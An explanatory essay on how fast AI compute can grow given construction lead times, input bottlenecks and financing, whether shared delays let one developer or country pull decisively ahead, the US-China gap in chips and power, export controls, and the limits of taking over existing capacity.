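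Customers' forecasts are only partly useful, because each customer may assume it will win business from the others. Wei said in July that every customer had told the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC still raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. By October it had nearly 20 fabs under construction. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei still couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink, because customers kept asking for more.

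TSMC has also sent staff to the United States to check whether data centers are being built and will have power. So far it has been satisfied with what they found. If they found many sites without power, TSMC would have a reason to build fewer fabs. A power shortage in 2027 could then reduce the supply of chips around 2030, even if the sites had power by then.

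## How can compute grow so fast when its parts take years to build?

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, although a new fab takes three to five years to reach full output and a new gas plant takes about as long. Lead times delay new capacity but don't determine how fast it grows. The compute that came online in 2025 resulted mostly from decisions companies made in 2024 or earlier. If they increase their orders each year, the amount delivered also grows each year, after a delay.

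### Delay and growth rate

Suppose every order takes L years to become working compute. The capacity that arrives in year t is then whatever companies ordered L years before:

arrivals(t) = orders(t − L)

If orders triple every year, arrivals also triple every year, whether the delay between them is six months or six years. A longer delay only makes arrivals smaller compared with current orders. With a two-year delay, this year's arrivals are a ninth of this year's orders.

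The delay matters when someone changes plans. Take a developer whose orders triple every year and arrive two years later. In year 3 it suddenly decides to order three times as much as it had planned, and it keeps doing so. In thousands of H100-equivalents, the result is:

| Year | Orders as planned | Arrivals as planned | Orders with the surge | Arrivals with the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
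| 2 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 3 | 81 | 9 | 243 | 9 |
| 4 | 243 | 27 | 729 | 27 |
| 5 | 729 | 81 | 2,187 | 243 |
| 6 | 2,187 | 243 | 6,561 | 729 |

In years 3 and 4, the developer receives the same amount of compute as under the old plan. In year 5, it receives nine times as much new compute as in year 4, and by the end of that year it has about 2.3 times as much in total as it would have had under the old plan. So a developer that discovered a much better use for compute would have to wait two years for the extra capacity it ordered, even in an industry that triples its output every year.

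Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in one quarter in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the company's servers weren't keeping up, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave.

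According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. A quarter is too short to build new data centers, so the extra money must have gone to capacity that was already built or ordered, or to higher prices.

Developers' suppliers also plan ahead. A developer that orders chips from TSMC in 2027 may wait only months for them because they come from a fab that TSMC started building in 2024, based on its own forecast of demand. OpenAI's chief financial officer writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance" (Friar, 2026).

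### The scarcest input

The rule that limits the number of finished chips also applies to whole data centers. If C, B and E are the gigawatts of chips, buildings and electricity that will be ready in a given year, the new compute that can run is

min(C, B, E)

If there are enough chips for 20 GW, buildings for 25 GW and electricity for 30 GW, the industry can switch on 20 GW. Turbines for another 10 GW would add nothing, because there would be no chips to use the power. Another 10 GW of chips would add only 5 GW, because the buildings would run out. A surge in orders therefore has to include every input that has no spare capacity.

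Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, yet Microsoft had chips that year that it couldn't plug in. A company can run short of power where it has buildings even while the industry as a whole is short of chips.

The rule is easy to misapply by comparing the growth rates of inputs instead of their amounts. A slow-growing input doesn't limit compute while there is still some to spare, or while AI companies can outbid other buyers for it. For example, a teaching calculator from Stanford assumes by default that chip production grows 45% a year, networking 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%, and it uses the lowest figure as the growth rate of usable compute. The page describes the calculator as a toy, and real compute has grown many times faster than 15% a year.

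Much of the recent growth has depended on AI companies outbidding other buyers for chips. If AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer output rises from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, AI companies will get over 40% more wafers even if TSMC's total output stays flat. Taking all the remaining output after that would give them only 16% more.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

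A delay leaves the growth rate alone only if the delay stays the same length. If each year's orders take longer to arrive than the last year's, arrivals grow more slowly than orders. Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an article for Epoch AI, argue that this is about to happen because larger expansions need slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
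|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about a year for each of the four tenfold steps. More than half of the increase comes from the new fab. The first three steps, up to the fab upgrade, add two years, or eight months each.

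Epoch AI thinks investors won't order everything at once, even though that would avoid repeated delays, because the cost is enormous and nobody knows what the compute will earn. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost around $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one expansion, see whether the resulting products make money, and then decide on the next. As lead times grow, they have to wait longer before each decision.

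Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

The five-year slip is larger than the longer lead time alone would suggest. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step adds a year, the last order would take 1.8 years longer to arrive than an order does today. If OpenAI kept increasing its orders at the old rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2032.

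Epoch AI gets a longer slip because it lets the delays "accumulate," though it doesn't set out the arithmetic. One assumption that reproduces its date is that OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time and doesn't start on the next expansion until the last one is finished. Each expansion is about a third of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34), so it takes 0.34 years longer than the one before:

| Expansion | Compute afterward | Extra time for this expansion | Total slip |
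|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | $73 billion | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | $351 billion | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 | $773 billion | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |

Five expansions that would have taken five years now take ten, which leaves OpenAI a little short of $1 trillion in 2035.

In practice, developers start new expansions before earlier ones are finished. In April 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, while earlier projects were still under construction. OpenAI is also having several campuses built at once. But investors are still cautious. Friar says OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals." If developers overlap some expansions and wait on others, the slip should fall between 1.8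 and 5 years.

The slip could be smaller still. Near the end of its article, Epoch AI gives the increase as eight months per tenfold step instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. The slip is 1.2 to 3.4 years at eight months and 0.6 to 1.7 years at four. The new-fab row may also overstate what one developer has to wait for, since TSMC already had nearly 20 fabs under construction by October 2026. Epoch AI mentions other ways to save time, such as getting permits before funding is in place, but still expects some slowdown.

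### How fast compute has grown since

OpenAI has so far grown faster than the forecast assumed. According to Friar, it had 0.2 GW of data center capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. That capacity tripled in 2025, while the company's computing power roughly quadrupled.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2.2-fold rate, which Epoch AI based on OpenAI's compute spending. That spending rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. But spending growth has accelerated as well. In November 2026, Epoch AI put it at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

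This is only a weak test of the forecast, because the slip after the first expansion in the reconstruction above is just four months, and most of it comes once a developer is spending hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does expect its power capacity to grow a little more slowly. It has internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025.

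The best current figure for the whole industry is still 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that growth had slowed further, but they weren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year covers growth since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

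The 2.5-fold rate applies to new chips, while the tripling in 2025 was in the total stock. If the number of chips added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches 2.5-fold too. Suppose the stock grew from 1 to 3 in 2025, so the industry added 2. If it adds 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 5, the stock reaches 8, which is 2.7-fold growth. Another year at the same rate gives 2.6-fold growth.

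Compute can grow much faster than power supply or budgets because chips deliver more computing power per watt and per dollar each year. If AI hardware gets 40% more computing power from each watt every year, the computing power of new chips can grow 2.5-fold a year while the electricity supply added for them grows only 1.8-fold. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that raises its annual spending by 70% gets about 2.2 times as much new compute.

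### Could money run out first?

Spending that grows 70% a year soon exceeds what most companies earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic has handled this. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing those plans, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

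Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and the systems around them. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would also cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

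The largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. Other companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack, the company renting the buildings, stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The case is good evidence that lenders will finance infrastructure costing far more than a developer's current revenue, but weaker evidence that they trust the developer, since Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 GW would cost as much as $690 billion, and Broadcom might not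 be able to guarantee most of that. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic's payments, the resale value of the equipment and Broadcom's own sales could all fall together.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects large technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. It also expects AI businesses to need more financing in 2027, and thinks their borrowing may already be raising interest rates worldwide. Investors have kept lending so far, and the warning is about what could happen if they lose confidence.

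The big cloud companies have started to depend on outside money too. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23% a year over the same period. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

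Amazon was nearly at that point by the spring. Its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months had risen 30% to $148.5 billion, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

All five companies can continue after crossing the line because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Their customers' revenue is also rising fast. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

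Smaller or more indebted companies will probably reach their limits first. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the primary bottleneck in AI construction. That may well be true for such companies, which have no search engine or online store to fund their data centers. Among the big five, Oracle's credit rating was under pressure in July, while the others could still borrow much more before a downgrade, according to FactSet (2026).

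For now, the industry seems shorter of chips than of money. Epoch AI found that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which wouldn't have happened if buyers had been running out of funds. Money could become the tighter limit within a few years. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Three more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about $4.9 trillion. Investors are unlikely to sustain that growth for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

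A financing crisis would slow compute growth much sooner than extra money could speed it up. A developer that runs out of money can cut its chip orders within months, and data centers its lenders have already paid for could then open half empty.

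## Do shared delays stop one rival from pulling ahead?

A delay that is the same for everyone doesn't change who is ahead. Suppose one developer orders 200,000 H100-equivalents and its rival orders 100,000. If both wait two years, the first still receives twice as many. The ratio changes only if one of them waits longer, or if being bigger helps a developer grow faster.

An equal delay also preserves a head start. If the leader places a large order in January and its rival places a matching one in July, the leader gets the extra compute six months earlier, however long the wait. A long wait gives the rival time to notice the leader's expansion, perhaps from satellite images of the site, but the rival's own chips still arrive six months later.

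### When one rival waits longer

Suppose two developers place orders of the same size, both increase them 2.5-fold a year, and one waits *d* years longer for delivery. The slower one is receiving chips it ordered *d* years further back, when its orders were smaller, so its deliveries are smaller by a factor of

2.5^d

A developer that waits six months longer than its rival falls behind in compute by a factor of 1.6. The factor is 2.5 for an extra year and 6.25 for two. After that, the ratio stays constant rather than growing each year.

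The leader often has a shorter wait because it reserved its place earlier. By July 2026, GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for 2031, so a newcomer could wait years longer than a company that reserved in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Their places in the queues may explain part of this increase, but they also had the most cash.

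A company that starts late can still wait less than its rivals if it already has the scarce input. In August 2024 the largest AI data center was Google's site in Papillion, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Three weeks later xAI, founded the year before, passed it with 100,000 at Colossus 1. xAI's advantage was an empty factory and a supply of portable turbines.

### Growth that speeds up with size

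In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a way for the leader to pull ahead even if all rivals face equally long delays. The paper is about whole economies, but much of its argument also applies to compute.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, by roughly the same percentage each year. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output and make still more workers, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

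Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. The formula comes from assuming that output grows at a rate of kY, so a country twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. With k = 0.1, two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 develop like this:

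| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 5, so it can describe a real economy only until land, materials or some other input runs short. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

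### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the trading bloc matters more than the single country, and bigger blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson replies that a leader therefore needs more than half of world output, which is a lot but possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

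The United States has long had more than half of the world's AI compute, but it relied on other countries to make most of that hardware. The second objection Davidson considers is that no country is self-sufficient. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand its chip production. Davidson answers that a sudden break might cut every country's output by two-thirds, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms. If its economy were doubling every year, it would recover from a loss that size in about 19 months.

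That reply is weak for chips. The loss wouldn't be equal, because Taiwan would keep TSMC's main fabs and the Netherlands would keep ASML. A country also couldn't recover in 19 months if it needed three to five years to bring a new fab to full output, and longer to learn to make the machines inside it. Davidson's reply works only if advanced AI speeds up this work as much as the rest of the economy.

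Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technology that the leader had to discover. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on each answer.

Ordinary business would also spread technology. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make better robots with their existing factories. American AI companies would compete for that business, and Germany would end up with the new robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the US richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He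 thinks a US-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort, and that a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow the others because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a bloc with a strong common ideology or a single country, whose government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

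Factories take much longer to copy than software. The basic principles of EUV lithography are public, yet Epoch AI expects no working Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. A rival that steals a chip design still needs a fab that can make it, so long lead times protect a leader's advantage in hardware more than its advantage in ideas.

### Adding lead times to the model

Davidson's formula has no construction delays. The following illustration adds them in a simple way. Suppose that capacity after each lead time is proportional to the square of capacity before it:

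C(next) = a × C(now)²

A rival twice as large then grows by twice as large a multiple in each round, much as in Davidson's formula. The constant *a* is the same for both rivals, so it cancels out when one divides the leader's capacity by the other's. What remains is that the ratio squares each round. With a lead of 10% and two years a round, the result is:

| Rounds | Years | Leader's capacity ÷ rival's |
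|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 21 |

A shared delay affects how fast the gap between rivals grows but doesn't stop it from growing. Both rivals wait equally long in each round, yet after five rounds one has 21 times as much compute as the other. Reaching that gap would take five years if each round took one year, and twenty if each took four.

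Nearly all of the growth in the lead depends on the squaring. If capacity after each round is proportional to the previous capacity raised to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, a 10% lead becomes 2.1-fold after five rounds instead of 21-fold. At a power of 1.2 it becomes 1.27-fold, and at a power of 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, it stays at 10%. Below 1, the rival catches up.

Squaring the growth factor every two years would also soon require an impossible amount of compute, starting from today's growth. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year grows 6.25-fold in two years. Squaring would raise that to 39-fold in the next two years and about 1,500-fold in the two after that. After those six years, a rival that started with 3 GW of chips would need roughly 150,000 GW, about 40 times the world's current electricity output, even if its chips did 40% more work per watt each year. Growth would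 have to slow before the end of the third two-year round, when the lead had only about doubled.

The leader could still pull away without such growth if it took more of a limited supply. Suppose factories deliver as many chips as they can, and each developer's share of the new chips is proportional to the square of what it already has. The lead grows more slowly than in the table because both developers also keep their old chips. If the total rises 6.25-fold every two years, a developer that starts with 10% more compute than its rival has 1.8 times as much after three rounds and 6.8 times as much after five. This would require a developer twice as big as another to get four times as many new chips, perhaps because it earns more from each one or can borrow more cheaply. Recent evidence points the other way, since Anthropic spends less on compute than OpenAI but has been increasing its spending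 faster.

### Can a lead of a few months be decisive?

Even if the ratio between two rivals' compute hardly changes, the leader might be far enough ahead to win. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Such gradual change is often called a soft takeoff.

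Kokotajlo's argument relies on military history. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

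Kokotajlo described how a project could build such a lead without out-inventing everyone else combined. The leader has the most discoveries to work with, because it can use its own secret ones as well as the public ones, so it makes new discoveries a little faster than any other project. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a soft takeoff would give one project the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

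Christiano replied that keeping discoveries secret is expensive. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research and compute, while one that keeps it secret has to rely on investors' money. If AI were making the whole economy grow very quickly, those investors would soon have little money compared with the companies that had been selling.

Christiano also objected that to have more compute than all the others combined, one project would need a large part of the world's spending, and would then be more like a coalition of states than a company. If it only had more compute than any single rival, and size mattered that much, investors would be missing an enormous opportunity by not funding a bigger project. He thought anyone predicting such a lead should explain why the market would fail so badly. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead of others and eventually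 win a war easily.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He still thought a company producing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff that lasted years would probably be far enough ahead for a DSA.

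In Davidson's formula, as with the two cars on the ramp, the time gap stays constant. The smaller country in the example above is always exactly five years behind, reaching an output of 10 in year 9 when the larger one reached it in year 4. The ratio of their outputs rises so sharply only because five years of growth come to multiply output by much more than they did at first.

The value of a head start in hardware therefore depends on how fast compute is growing. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month lead gives a developer about 1.6 times its rival's new compute, compared with 3.2 times if it grows tenfold a year. As long as fabs and power plants hold growth near its current rate, ordering hardware a few months earlier is useful but falls far short of giving a developer Bostrom's decisive advantage.

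### China has the power and the United States has the chips

The United States and China are the clearest real case of unequal delays. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity from 2026 to 2030, an average of 300 GW a year. That is about three and a half times what US developers planned to add in 2026, though two-thirds of China's growth is due to come from renewables. OpenAI has warned the US government about an "electron gap," and Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply.

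So far, China's power supply has done little to help it expand compute. China has only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power from the cooling equipment on the roofs. To help judge which buildings were running, they looked for colored blurs in satellite images, which show that fans are turning. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That was about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, and is between 5% and 6% of the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had by late November.

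Horinger wasn't built especially quickly either. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of computing equipment running, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Stargate Abilene reached 824 MW in less time. One Horinger building was almost finished in February 2025 but didn't start operating until about May 2026. A shortage of chips could explain the delay, but the building was also missing some of its cooling towers.

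Huawei's chips also deliver less compute per unit of electricity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2, so it needs about two and a half times as much power for the same compute. China can make up for this by using more power if it can get enough chips.

### Why China's wait for chips is longer

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker than Nvidia's, they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Export controls keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying EUV lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to.

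High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest input for now. The company has been using up a foreign stockpile, and China's own production is only starting to grow. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

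These limits will probably reduce China's share of the world's compute. If the amount of compute sold worldwide grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 34 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei will have supplied less than 3% of it. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but China would need large imports to keep a 10% share.

DeepSeek is planning a data center of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. With the same compute per megawatt as Horinger, it would need up to 480,000 H100-equivalents to fill, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026.

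### What export controls change

Chinese companies can also use smuggled chips or rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that China's remote access to foreign data centers would rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

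The US government can therefore change how long China waits much faster than either country can build a fab. In January 2026 it began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters have to show, among other things, that there are enough chips for American buyers. According to *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

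Chip sales to China like these also leave fewer chips for American developers, because the world's fabs are full and can't make more until they expand. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage gives the United States both more leverage and more reason to be careful about where each chip goes (CNAS, 2026).

But the government restricted compute rental with a rule that took effect on November 19. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in other places under a US arms embargo.

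Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several linked data centers. The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

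Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they have to stop, Chinese developers could lose compute much faster than Huawei could replace it. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than three years to produce the 2.8 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2027.

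## How much could a developer gain by taking over capacity that already exists?

Taking over existing capacity can give a developer more compute within days, because the chips are already installed and powered. But a developer with 12% of the world's working AI compute could grow at most about eightfold this way, even if it captured all the rest. The whole industry grows by roughly that much in two years, and the developer could make this gain only once.

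The lawful ways to take over existing compute are to rent it, buy a company that owns it, or reassign chips within one company. A government could also order companies to pool what they have. Theft and hacking are also possible, but the obstacles are different.

### Who uses the compute now

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. In September, Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five on the same date. The last two columns below compare these estimates with the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating then:

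| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working compute | Most it could grow by capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3–2.2 million | 11–15% | 7- to 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million | 10–13% | 8- to 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8–1.7 million | 7–10% | 10- to 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million | 6–8% | 12- to 16-fold |
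| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.7 million | 4–5% | 20- to 26-fold |

Together the five account for about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the total. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, the systems that choose posts and ads on social media, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch usually works backward from power capacity or spending, with some guesswork. Google and Meta are the hardest to estimate because each divides its chips between its AI lab and other businesses. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures probably leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run those developers' models for cloud customers. Including them would add roughly 25% to each figure.

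These figures are for the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have probably gained share since. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the two to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He forecasts that the industry will add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, with half of the new capacity going to these two companies by the end of 2027. New chips deliver three to five times as much compute per watt as the previous generation, so their half would provide more compute than everything installed earlier.

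On that forecast, the two companies would take over the market mostly by reserving new chips. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer that reserved all of a year's new supply would end that year with at least 60% of the total, without taking existing chips from anyone else.

### The ceiling on capture

A developer with a share *s* of the world's compute can grow at most 1/*s* by capture, since it can't take more than all of it. At 12%, that is 8.3-fold. If the industry's compute grows *g*-fold a year, the number of years it needs to grow by the same amount is

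t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

With threefold growth, t is 1.9 years. At 2.5-fold growth, it is 2.3 years.

Epoch AI estimates that if a leading developer had no more compute to take over from others, AI investment would have to more than double every year for the developer to keep quadrupling its own compute, even as chips improve.

The ceiling limits how much compute a developer can have, but not how far it can get ahead of a rival. Suppose two rivals have 100 chips each. If one rents 50 more from a third company, it leads 150 to 100. If it rents 50 of its rival's chips instead, it leads 150 to 50 and has three times as many chips as its rival.

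A developer would run out of money well before it had taken over all existing capacity. Renting the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that the industry had probably sold by September 2026 would cost $700 billion a year at $2 an hour each. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August. The price would also rise as a developer rented more, because the remaining users would be the ones who valued their chips most. Much of the capacity also isn't for rent at any given moment. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster of chips and found that other customers had already booked everything.

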